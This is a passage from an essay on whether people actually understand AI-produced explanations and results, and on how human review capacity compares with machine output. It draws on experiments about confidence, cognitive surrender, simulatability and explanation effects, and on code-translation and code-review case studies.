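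### Confidence without better judgement

An explanation can raise confidence even if it gives readers nothing they can check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The model had answered trivia and multiple-choice questions that most non-specialists find difficult. The researchers measured how well participants told right answers from wrong ones by how often they rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

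Participants scored 59 to 60% with the models' ordinary explanations, compared with 75 to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the information in those probabilities about the models' reliability.

A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Long explanations raised people's confidence more than short ones, and short ones raised it more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For one model, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the bare statements nine. But participants told right answers from wrong ones no better with the long versions (54%) than with the bare statements (57%).

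Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that sounds unsure when its internal probability is low, by analysing only the cases where the wording matched that probability. People became better at telling which answers to doubt, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. The wording helped them spot doubtful answers but did not give them the knowledge to replace those answers. The models in this study, such as GPT-3.5, are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

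*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped using it. A learner who feels sure of a proof may therefore have picked up that feeling from the explainer's tone.

### Adopting answers unexamined

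*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. This differs from ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator for a sum that the user has set up and can roughly estimate. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known original question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

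Participants could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to answer correctly or incorrectly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that correct advice improved people's scores, while faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people without AI. Consulting the assistant raised confidence even when it led to wrong answers. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, people accepted 93% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives a lower figure, 73.2%, for wrong answers across all three experiments.

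The figures may differ because one experiment rewarded accuracy. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people rejected 42% of faulty advice when accuracy was rewarded, compared with 20% when it was not. Shaw cautioned that the experiments used structured puzzles in a controlled setting, so they cannot show how people use AI in general. People who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed hard thinking less, deferred to it more often.

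AI advice can also stop people from noticing that they do not know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that the AI in the study nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while people who could ask the AI declined 3%.

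In another, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. When a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, people with AI asked for advice less often and got 17% right, still about half the score of people without it. The questions were chosen to make the AI fail, so these results don't measure how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. The effect on "I don't know" still matters for learning, because someone who has stopped noticing a gap in their knowledge has no reason to study it.

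### Illusions of understanding in science

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI could give whole scientific fields a false sense of understanding. They say AI appeals to scientists because it could overcome human limits. It could read more papers than a person can, stand in for human participants, analyse enormous data sets and judge other people's work without apparent bias. Scientists therefore have reason to treat it as a trusted partner.

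A premise from psychology is that people who rely on a knowledgeable partner tend to count the partner's knowledge as their own. If so, scientists who trust an AI system would overestimate how well they understand what it produces.

Messeri and Crockett also argue that AI could narrow what scientists study. If AI makes some kinds of research faster and cheaper, scientists will favour questions that suit it, and AI systems may displace people with different viewpoints. Scientists in such a field would find it hard to see what was missing. They might think they were exploring every hypothesis when they were exploring only those that AI can test, or believe that AI's output reflected no particular viewpoint. Messeri and Crockett conclude that scientists could produce more while understanding less.

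The psychological premise has experimental support, although much of it comes from experiments with ordinary people and everyday devices. The claim about entire fields is a forecast. The mathematics of autumn 2026 fits it poorly so far, since mathematicians said openly that they had learned very little from the AI-written proofs. Readers know they haven't understood an unreadable proof, so a clear summary with a hidden mistake would be more likely to give them the illusion of understanding.

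One reply is that scientists have never had complete explanations. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that this does no harm as long as they treat every explanation as provisional and keep trying to prove it wrong. He recommends formal models and preregistration, which means recording predictions and the planned analysis before seeing the data. A scientist could do the same with an AI's explanation by writing down what it implies for an experiment nobody has run.

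Keil, who helped discover the illusion, offers another reply in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010). He accepts that individual understanding is coarse and full of gaps, perhaps even among scientists, but points out that science works anyway because scientists learn to use what other people understand. A biologist who relies on a statistician has not failed as a biologist, and an AI system might be one more expert to consult.

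The comparison holds only if somebody can question the expert. Other statisticians can examine the statistician's work and tell the biologist about any mistakes. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, there was no human expert to consult on the parts Claude had worked out.

### Trust with a track record

Trust in a source is well founded when people can see how often it has been right about similar questions. Weather forecasters earn it because anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. The confidence figures in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks worked in a similar way, because the researchers had adjusted them to match how often the AI was right. People benefited as much from those figures alone as from the figures and explanations together. People can therefore use AI advice well without understanding the reasons for it, if they know when to rely on it.

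A track record supports trust only in cases like those it covers. Suppose an AI system has read 950 of 1,000 scans correctly, but only three of the patients had a certain rare disease. We can learn almost nothing from that total about how well the system detects the disease. A record of correct answers also doesn't show that the accompanying explanations are correct. An AI system that announces a new kind of theory has no record with theories of that kind, so readers have to examine the theory itself.

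### Making people think first

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's can discourage them from accepting its answer automatically. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with other "cognitive forcing functions" such as making people wait for the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these measures led people to accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose a design by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

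Hiding the advice behind a button is not enough. Marcoccia and colleagues ran two experiments that differed only in whether participants had to request the advice or saw it automatically. Participants who earned nothing extra for accuracy said "I don't know" 2% of the time when they had to request the advice and 1% of the time when they saw it automatically.

An explainer can also contrast its reason with the user's probable reason. In the maze, it might say, "You may prefer the left exit because the widest path leads towards it, but that path is a dead end." Buçinca and colleagues tested such explanations in a later study of 628 people. Those who received them became better at deciding on their own than those who received ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Improvement in people's own decisions is stronger evidence of learning than a rise in accepted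 advice. However, Asher and colleagues found no detectable gain when their tutor explained people's own errors in equations, so the benefit may depend on the task. The explainer also has to predict the user's mistake, which is difficult for a result that nobody has taught before.

Showing the case for another answer gives people a reason to hesitate. Bansal and colleagues tried an adaptive version, which explained only the recommended answer when the AI's confidence was high and also explained the runner-up when it was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their final decisions did not become significantly more accurate. They may have doubted the recommendation without being able to work out the right answer. Opposing explanations also take longer to read, and participants who always saw explanations for both answers were less likely to find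 them useful.

The maze experiments support making each claim easy to check, which takes little effort from readers but more from whoever designs the explanation. An explanation of the faulty room-booking function, for example, could list what the function returns for particular requests, which a reader can confirm by running it. She should also choose some requests herself, because an explainer could list only requests that the function handles correctly.

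## Testing whether a person understood

A person may judge an AI system well, accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, and still be unable to use the result herself. Testing whether she understands it requires a task she can't do without understanding. The table ranks eight measures, from least to most, by how much a good score can show about understanding, using the calendar function as the example.

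| Measure | Example | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the function, from 1 to 7? | She may never have tried to explain it. |
| Recall | With which month does the function start its year? (March) | She may have memorised a sentence. |
| Predicting the output | What does it return for 1 March 2027? (1, for Monday) | She may have done the arithmetic without knowing why it works. |
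| Predicting the output for a changed input | What if the year is 2028? (3, for Wednesday, because of the leap day) | She may know about calendars but not about the function. |
| Finding a planted error | One entry in the table is wrong. Which one? | She may remember the original table. |
| Solving a transfer problem | Adapt the function to the Julian calendar. | She may have seen the solution before. |
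| Teaching someone else | Teach a newcomer, who then adapts the function alone. | The newcomer may have needed little teaching. |
| Delayed test without AI | Solve a new transfer problem a month later. | Little, if the problem really is new. |

The order is approximate. Researchers can add a delay to any of the other tests, and it is most informative with a transfer problem. Poor scores on the demanding tests are harder to interpret, because someone may understand the function but teach it badly, or may have understood it once and forgotten it.

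Another option is to ask people what a rule means. In a 2016 experiment, Muggleton and colleagues showed 78 students short logic programs that defined family relations under meaningless names such as "p". Students who recognised that one program defined "grandparent" correctly answered an average of 6.56 out of seven questions about it, compared with 5.04 for those who gave it a wrong name.

Adak and colleagues rank research on AI tutors in a similar way, on five levels from checks of a tutor's components to evidence of transfer or delayed retention. For 49 of the 88 studies they reviewed, the strongest evidence was a judgement of how good the teaching looked. They stress that the levels rank the claims a study can support, so a careful study at a low level may be better than a careless one at a high level.

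Teaching someone else also tests whether people can preserve a result without the machine. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) proposes three conditions for a machine's discovery to change what a population does. The discovery must be beyond what people usually find, people must be able to learn it and pass it on, and they must be able to see that it works better. A test of one learner shows only whether that person can learn the discovery. To test whether people can pass it on, researchers can set up a chain in which each person learns from the one before.

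### Predicting what a system will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict what a system will do, including on changed inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) recounts that DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted a similar definition for its programme on explainable AI. In the usual test, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out formally, people predict what the system will do first without the explanation and then with it, as in the test by Mayne and colleagues. If the second predictions are right more often, the explanation may have helped. People might also improve because they had a second try, so a comparison group should predict twice without an explanation.

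In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran influential tests of whether five methods of explaining classifiers helped people predict the classifiers' outputs. They included enough of the classifiers' mistakes that participants could not do well by just giving the correct answer. The explanations clearly helped in very few cases, and participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it had helped.

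*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) takes the opposite view. It treats a positive correlation between simulatability and people's judgements of usefulness as established, so it uses a trained model's predictions to estimate how useful an explanation would be to people. The two positions are compatible if the correlation is positive but weak. In that case, ratings would still be a poor guide to which of two explanations to give a learner, so researchers who can run the prediction test should not rely on them.

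Using language models in place of people makes the test cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can bypass the explanation, because a capable model may already be able to work out how another model would answer. The choice of reader can even reverse the result. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weaker models predict the behaviour and made the stronger ones worse at it. The trained models had made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, and many were wrong. This result doesn't show whether people would respond like the weaker models or the stronger ones. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a version of the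 test that uses both people and language models.

Simulatability matters most when people have to anticipate a system's decisions, such as which loans it will refuse. For a proof, it is more useful to ask readers whether the proof would still work if one of its assumptions changed, because it hardly matters whether they can predict what the AI would write next.

### The ultra-strong criterion as a formula

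Ai and colleagues turned Michie's ultra-strong criterion into a quantity that researchers can measure, the explanation effect. In the notation of a later trial, with some symbols left out, it is

E_ex = τ_ex(H₂, M(E)) − τ_h(H₁, E)

E is a set of examples, and M(E) is the explanation that machine M produces after learning from them. H₁ and H₂ are groups chosen at random from the same population. H₁ studies only the examples, while H₂ studies the explanation. Both groups then put their material away and answer new questions. Each τ is a group's mean score, so the effect is H₂'s mean score minus H₁'s.

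A positive effect is necessary but not sufficient to meet the criterion. A useless explanation would produce a positive difference about half the time by chance, so researchers also need a statistical test. A negative effect means the explanation did harm.

Muggleton and colleagues published the first experiment on the criterion in 2018, using an invented chemistry problem. The 43 participants, students with some training in logic programming, saw a list of reactions between substances with names such as "aa" and "ab", along with examples of pairs of substances that did or did not give off energy. The hidden rule was that a pair gives off energy if a chain of exactly two reactions leads from one substance to the other. This rule has the same structure as the grandparent relation.

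One group of 22 participants tried to work out the rule from the examples and answered questions, then saw the rule that a learning program had found and answered questions again. The other 21 did an unrelated task before they saw the rule, which showed whether the first group's attempt had made a difference. Participants could not learn the rule from the examples, but they applied the program's rule correctly once they had it.

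This shows that some rules are hard for people to find but easy to use. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because people can apply a rule mechanically while looking at it. In the students' earlier test on family relations, the rule stayed on the screen during at least the first question. The later definition of the explanation effect avoids this problem by requiring people to answer without the material.

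### An explanation that made people worse

Ai and colleagues tested explanations of game strategy. In their first three trials, they used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They therefore disguised the game as the "Island Game", in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

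Participants chose moves in 15 positions, studied some examples and then chose moves in 15 more. Some positions allowed a win in one move, others in two or three. Everyone found out which example moves were right, and half also received explanations based on rules that a program had learned. The main analysis compared 29 people in each group.

| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
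| One | No clear difference |
| Two | Better than studying examples alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Performance fell after the explanation (p = 0.005) |

The researchers attribute this pattern to the two limits of their "cognitive window". A rule has to be short enough to learn, and applying it has to take less mental work than solving the problem without it. Anyone can see a win in one move, so the rule for finding one saved no work. The rule for a win in two moves was to make two threats at once while the opponent had none. It was short, and it spared players from working through the opponent's replies. The rule for three moves had seven parts, and participants seem to have learned only some of them.

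The harm is plausible, but the explanation for it needs another test. Ai and colleagues used what these same participants wrote about their strategies to estimate how many parts people could learn, so they confirmed the limit with the same data that had suggested it. They also left out people who had started unusually well or badly. Nobody described the strategy for winning in three moves well, yet about half of the moves people were trying to describe were correct. A test based only on written descriptions would therefore have missed some of what they could do.

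### Language models as the teacher

Experts had written the templates for these explanations by hand, which takes too long to repeat for every new subject. In September 2025, Muggleton and colleagues reported a trial of explanations written by language models. The explanations were meant to teach "active learning", the strategy of choosing whichever test will reveal the most. Participants had to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by adding power at a point they chose and seeing whether a lightbulb came on.

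A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules. Two language models described the rules in English, and a more capable model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned the descriptions into explanations. Three models scored the explanations. The researchers then checked the top quarter for technical errors and chose from among them.

They scored people's choices by how much each test would reveal. If p is the share of suspected gates in the smaller of the two groups that a test separates, the test reveals

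−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight suspected gates, a test that splits them four and four reveals 1 bit, while one that splits them one and seven reveals 0.54. The researchers divided each score by the best one available in that circuit. They also tested whether people could use the strategy to find a clog in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

After exclusions, 40 people had studied alone, 62 had received the language models' explanations and 42 had received short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

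The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. On circuits, those with expert explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations above those who had studied alone, while the language models' explanations made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that the expert explanations helped, because the comparison was exploratory and the groups were small.

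Muggleton and colleagues blame the length and complexity of the language models' explanations. The experts used fewer than 40 words to explain how to choose the best test, which is essentially to make the smaller group as large as possible. The language model used about 300 and introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder". Reading this may have taken more effort than solving the problem. The models that scored the explanations did not penalise the extra complexity, and even scored such explanations higher than the templates from the Island Game.

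Another possible reason is that one of the chosen explanations appears to be wrong. Suppose four gates stand in a row before the bulb, and someone adds power between gates 2 and 3. If the bulb stays dark, the fault must be in gate 3 or 4, so gates 1 and 2 are fine. But the explanation lists gates 1 and 2 as possibly faulty whatever the test shows. The trial therefore cannot show whether a shorter, fully correct explanation from a language model would have worked. Newer models might also write better explanations.

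### A worked study design

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI's explanation helps people understand the calendar function. They randomly assign programmers who have never seen the function to four groups. Those who receive material study it for half an hour, and everyone takes the same test a week later without AI. On the test, they predict outputs for changed inputs, find planted errors and adapt the function to new calendars. The scores are invented.

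| Group | Material | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No material | Only a description of what the function does | 38% |
| Result alone | The function and ten dates with their weekdays | 52% |
| AI explanation | The same, plus the AI's explanation | 61% |
| Human explanation | The same, plus a programmer's explanation | 64% |

The group without material shows how well people do using only what they already know. The group with the result alone matters most, because it corresponds to Michie's people who study the data by themselves. The AI's explanation added nine points to what people scored with the result alone. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect is 9/20, or 0.45 standard deviations. A company that compared its explanation with no material could report an effect of 1.15 standard deviations.

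Before the study, the researchers need to decide how many people to recruit. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For d = 0.45, n is about 78, which makes 312 people in four groups. If a fifth of them are likely to miss the delayed test, the researchers should start with 98 per group. With only 20 per group, they would miss an effect of this size about seven times in ten.

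With 78 people per group, the nine-point gain has a margin of error of about six points. The same margin applies to the three-point difference between the AI's explanation and the programmer's, so the study can't show which is better. Detecting a true three-point difference would take about 700 people per group. The researchers should also name their main comparison in advance. If they want to test the AI's explanation against all three other groups and correct for the added chance of a false alarm, they need about 104 people per group.

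By a similar calculation, the 2025 trial, with 40 and 62 people in its two groups, would have missed an effect of 0.45 about 40% of the time. Its result is evidence against a large benefit from the language models' explanations but does not rule out a moderate one.

### Ways to overestimate an explanation

Test scores are too high if participants can still use the AI while answering. Asking them not to use it is not enough, as the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's coding study showed. The circuit trial included questions with hidden instructions that would appear only if someone copied the page into a chatbot.

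People can do well on an immediate test because the material is still fresh in their memory, as Roediger and Karpicke's experiment on rereading showed. Researchers who can give only one test should therefore usually delay it, although more people will drop out before taking it.

A test that reuses practice questions rewards people for remembering answers. In the Island Game, the final positions were rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15. This was fair to both groups, but a player who remembered a position could have done well without learning the strategy. The person or system that writes the explanation shouldn't see the test.

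The model that explains a result should not grade what people learned, because it may repeat its own mistakes. Muggleton and colleagues describe an explanation in which DeepSeek R1 gave a method that fails for many circuits. DeepSeek R1 scored the explanation 8, and o3-mini, which had not written any of the explanations, scored it 9. Using a different model to grade therefore does not solve the problem. A person who gave the same faulty method on a test might also have received high marks from both models.

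### When nobody knows the right answer

For a new result, there may be no expert who can write an answer key, but researchers can often still set questions whose answers they can check afterwards. In the circuit trial, a formula gave the value of every test, so no expert had to judge each choice. Similarly, an examiner can run a program a learner has changed, or use Lean to check a lemma the learner has adapted.

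In science, a new experiment can show whether a learner's prediction was right. But a correct prediction is little evidence that she understood the explanation if people without it would have predicted the same result. The machine's prediction is a poor substitute for the experiment, because the machine may be wrong.

Planted errors also work without an expert. An examiner who doesn't understand a program can change one line, confirm that the output is now wrong for some input, and ask the learner to find the fault. She knows where the error is because she put it there. For a proof, she has to choose the change more carefully, because a step that Lean rejects may still be true and only need a different argument.

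A related case with a known outcome can serve as a transfer problem. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has a symmetry much like the zeta function's, but some of its zeros lie where the Riemann Hypothesis would rule them out. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore fail for this function at some step. An examiner could ask a learner who has studied Alpöge's proof to find that step and say which property of the zeta function it uses. The examiner does not need to know the answer, because specialists can test the learner's claim by calculation or in Lean.

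## Human learning speed and the rate of machine output

A learner who can find the step where a new proof fails for a different function has probably studied the proof for months. Most machine-produced results will never get that much attention, because AI systems produce them faster than people can study them. How much faster depends on what studying a result involves, and reading it is only a small part.

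### How fast people read and learn

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Education Progress puts most adults between 175 and 300, and the laboratory limit at about 800. If OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript has 400 words a page, an average reader could read it in under five hours. Yet mathematicians had learned very little from it after two weeks, so something other than reading speed held them back.

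Checking takes far longer. Twelve referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture and then said they were 99% certain it was correct. That case is extreme, but even an ordinary mathematics paper can take a referee months. The speed of careful code review depends on the code and the reviewer. The calculations below assume 200 lines an hour, or one line every 18 seconds.

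A person needs years of training before any of this. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones argued that a growing "burden of knowledge" makes each generation of researchers study longer. According to *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), his account also predicts narrower expertise and more collaboration. *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty* (2024) cites his findings that inventors are older when they get their first patent and that research teams have grown. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) objects that the extra study uses up researchers' most creative years.

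Long training may not be necessary for every contribution. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) finds that teams with many first-time authors tend to produce more disruptive research. But this is only an association, and a fresh eye for new ideas is of limited help in following a difficult existing argument.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, a much-quoted figure that seems to offer a single speed limit for human learning. For example, an advanced typist types two words a second, with about five characters each. English letters are so predictable that each carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. The rates for other activities are fairly close. The record holder for memorising binary digits learned 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second, and people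 read at 28 to 45 bits a second.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, although he found it convincing for conscious tasks. Using the estimate as a speed of learning raises a different objection. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. It does not measure how long people take to grasp an idea or whether they can use it later.

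Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second may describe a limit on how fast people take in information, but it can't be used to predict how long they need to understand a proof. The calendar function's table, for example, contains only about 34 bits, and someone as fast as the record holder could memorise it in seven seconds without understanding it. Kittens raised among vertical stripes developed differently wired brains, but Zheng and Meister calculate that a kitten that had perfectly learned its new surroundings would have acquired only about two bits. At 10 bits a second, that should take a fifth of a second.

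### A million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 a single engineer, Sumner, supervised the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this with Claude. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025.

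At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote 1,300 lines a minute. One copy translated a piece of the program, two others saw only the changed code and were told to find reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. After 11 days the new version passed all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, and Sumner accepted a change that added 1,009,272 lines. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

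At 200 lines an hour, reading the added lines would take 5,046 hours, or about two and a half years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Sumner instead checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" alongside the original. He could work this way because the translation followed the original closely. In his view, anyone who understood the old code would understand the new code, so people had little left to learn.

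Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and failed after it. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig and Rust versions of a line were almost identical, and the line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig ran the whole line in every version of the program, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the program stopped adding the file.

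By Sumner's own account, the team fixed all 19 known regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The count of 19 excludes any regressions that nobody has noticed yet.

### Who reviewed the extra code

The Bun translation was a single project by someone who knew the program thoroughly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

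The average number of code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al.'s main estimate of the gain associated with AI is smaller, at 1.46 times, because other things at the company changed too. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The table applies the reported percentages to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

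| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that this measure misses many defects and gives little information about how easy the code will be to maintain. It also does not measure whether developers still know what their colleagues have built, which they used to learn partly by reviewing it.

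The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Among "fleet operators", contributors whose work shows heavy automation, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the shortfall.

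Developers already use AI to help them keep up. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved attention. These results do not show that AI review solves the problem of volume.

### Why counting lines misleads

At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 85,000 hours to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, or about 42 working years. Forty-two people could finish in roughly a year, but each would know only a small fraction of the argument.

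People want the idea behind a proof, so they don't need to read its code. In a classic puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and prove that they can't, but the record of its search would be very long. A shorter proof uses the colours of the squares. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A reader who sees this understands the result in a minute and can extend it to larger boards.

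The Riemann proof may contain no comparably short idea. Mathematicians have been simplifying the classification of finite simple groups for decades, and it still fills thousands of pages. So 42 years is a poor estimate of the work ahead, which could take a few specialists several months or an entire field a generation.

Code without a formal proof needs more attention to individual lines. One short idea, that the new program should do what the old one did, explains nearly all of Bun's million lines, but knowing this would not have helped anyone find the line that dropped a file.

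### A model of expert hours

A simple model can show how much AI explanation would have to help. Let N be the number of results that machines produce in a year, s the share worth understanding, and h the hours an expert needs to understand one without AI help. Let H be the expert hours available each year, and k the factor by which AI explanation cuts the hours per result. Experts keep up if

N × s × h / k ≤ H, which means k ≥ N × s × h / H

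In an invented example, 5% of 10,000 results are worth 400 hours of study each, and 50 experts can each spare 1,000 hours. Without AI help, the study would take 200,000 hours, but the experts have only 50,000, so AI must speed up learning by a factor k of at least 4.

If output then doubles every year and everything else stays the same, the required factor also doubles every year. The last column adds one hour per result for an expert to decide whether the result is worth studying.

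| Year | Results | Understood if k stays at 4 | Factor needed | Factor needed with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 of 500 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 500 of 2,000 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 500 of 4,000 | 32 | None is enough |

By the end of the fourth year, there is a backlog of 5,500 worthwhile results, which would take 11 years to work through even if the machines produced nothing more. A better explainer only delays this, by one year if k rises from 4 to 8. In the fourth year, screening alone would take 80,000 hours, more than the experts have, so they would have to let an AI system choose what they read.

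The actual values of k for new results are unknown, because the trials of AI tutors measured scores on familiar material. The time developers saved with the coding assistant TARS corresponds to a factor of about 1.3. If machine output doubles every year, that gains less than five months. There is probably also an upper limit on k. If an expert needs 40 hours of her own effort to understand a result, however well an AI explains it, k cannot exceed 10.

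Training more experts would raise H, but slowly. A student who begins a five-year doctorate now would finish after output had doubled five times, to 32 times its present level.

The model's values for s may be too pessimistic. More results don't necessarily mean more ideas worth learning, since some results repeat others and some become obsolete. If only about 500 a year are ever worth learning, the required factor stays at 4, although somebody still has to find those 500. The yearly doubling is also assumed rather than forecast.

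To maintain its old coverage, the company that He and colleagues studied would have had to cut the time per review by about half, or by more if larger changes take longer to review. Instead, it mostly reduced the share of changes that people examined.

### Choosing what to understand

The option that takes the least effort is to understand what a result states and leave its proof to a checker. Leech and colleagues report that one paper in OpenAI's October release has 199 pages, while its formal statement has nine lines. According to The Decoder, Tao has suggested organising large mathematical challenges in which proof assistants verify the solutions, so people would need to agree only on the statements. The drawback is that, as with the Riemann proof, people learn that a result is true but not why.

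Sumner's review of Bun relied partly on samples. Sampling works well for estimating general quality. If 300 randomly chosen results contain no serious mistake, a reader can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the results contain one. Sampling is much worse at finding particular mistakes. Reading a random tenth of Bun's new lines would take about 500 hours and would cover only about two of the 19 regressions, if each came from a single line. The reader might not recognise even those. Samples also have to be random, or at least not chosen by the system whose work is under review.

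The usual response to the burden of knowledge is to divide the work among specialists, and Keil's defence of science as a shared enterprise supports this. A group can then understand more than any one member could. But mistakes can arise where one specialist's part meets another's, and the group may miss an idea that connects two distant parts. The group also has to find a specialist for each part, which is difficult when a machine has combined fields that few people know together.

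Another option is to release results at a pace readers can manage. For companies, He and colleagues recommend something close to this. They think companies should plan review capacity as carefully as the writing of code, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Tao compares AI in mathematics to cars, which clogged streets built for people and then led to highways and sprawl. To keep mathematics "walkable", Tao proposes "AI planning", modelled on urban planning. Neither proposal requires anyone to withhold finished results. Withholding them would delay useful ones, and a laboratory that waited might see a competitor publish first. It would also achieve little unless people used the extra time to read.

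The remaining choice is to leave some results unread until somebody needs them. Tao's proposed libraries of rough proofs would allow this, because people could refine the proofs that turned out to matter. If the results are formally checked, the main risk is that a valuable idea may go unnoticed. An error in an unchecked result can spread to everything built on it, as a sign error did in OpenAI's October release. An unread program is riskier still, since it may already be in use.

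### The value of people who can follow the machines

All these choices require people who can judge what matters. The economist Filipe Campante argues that AI will make such experts more valuable even as it degrades their expertise. He bases this on an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some readers had to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, while a control group saw only real ones. The first group came to trust news less, including news from the *Süddeutsche*, but they visited its website more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

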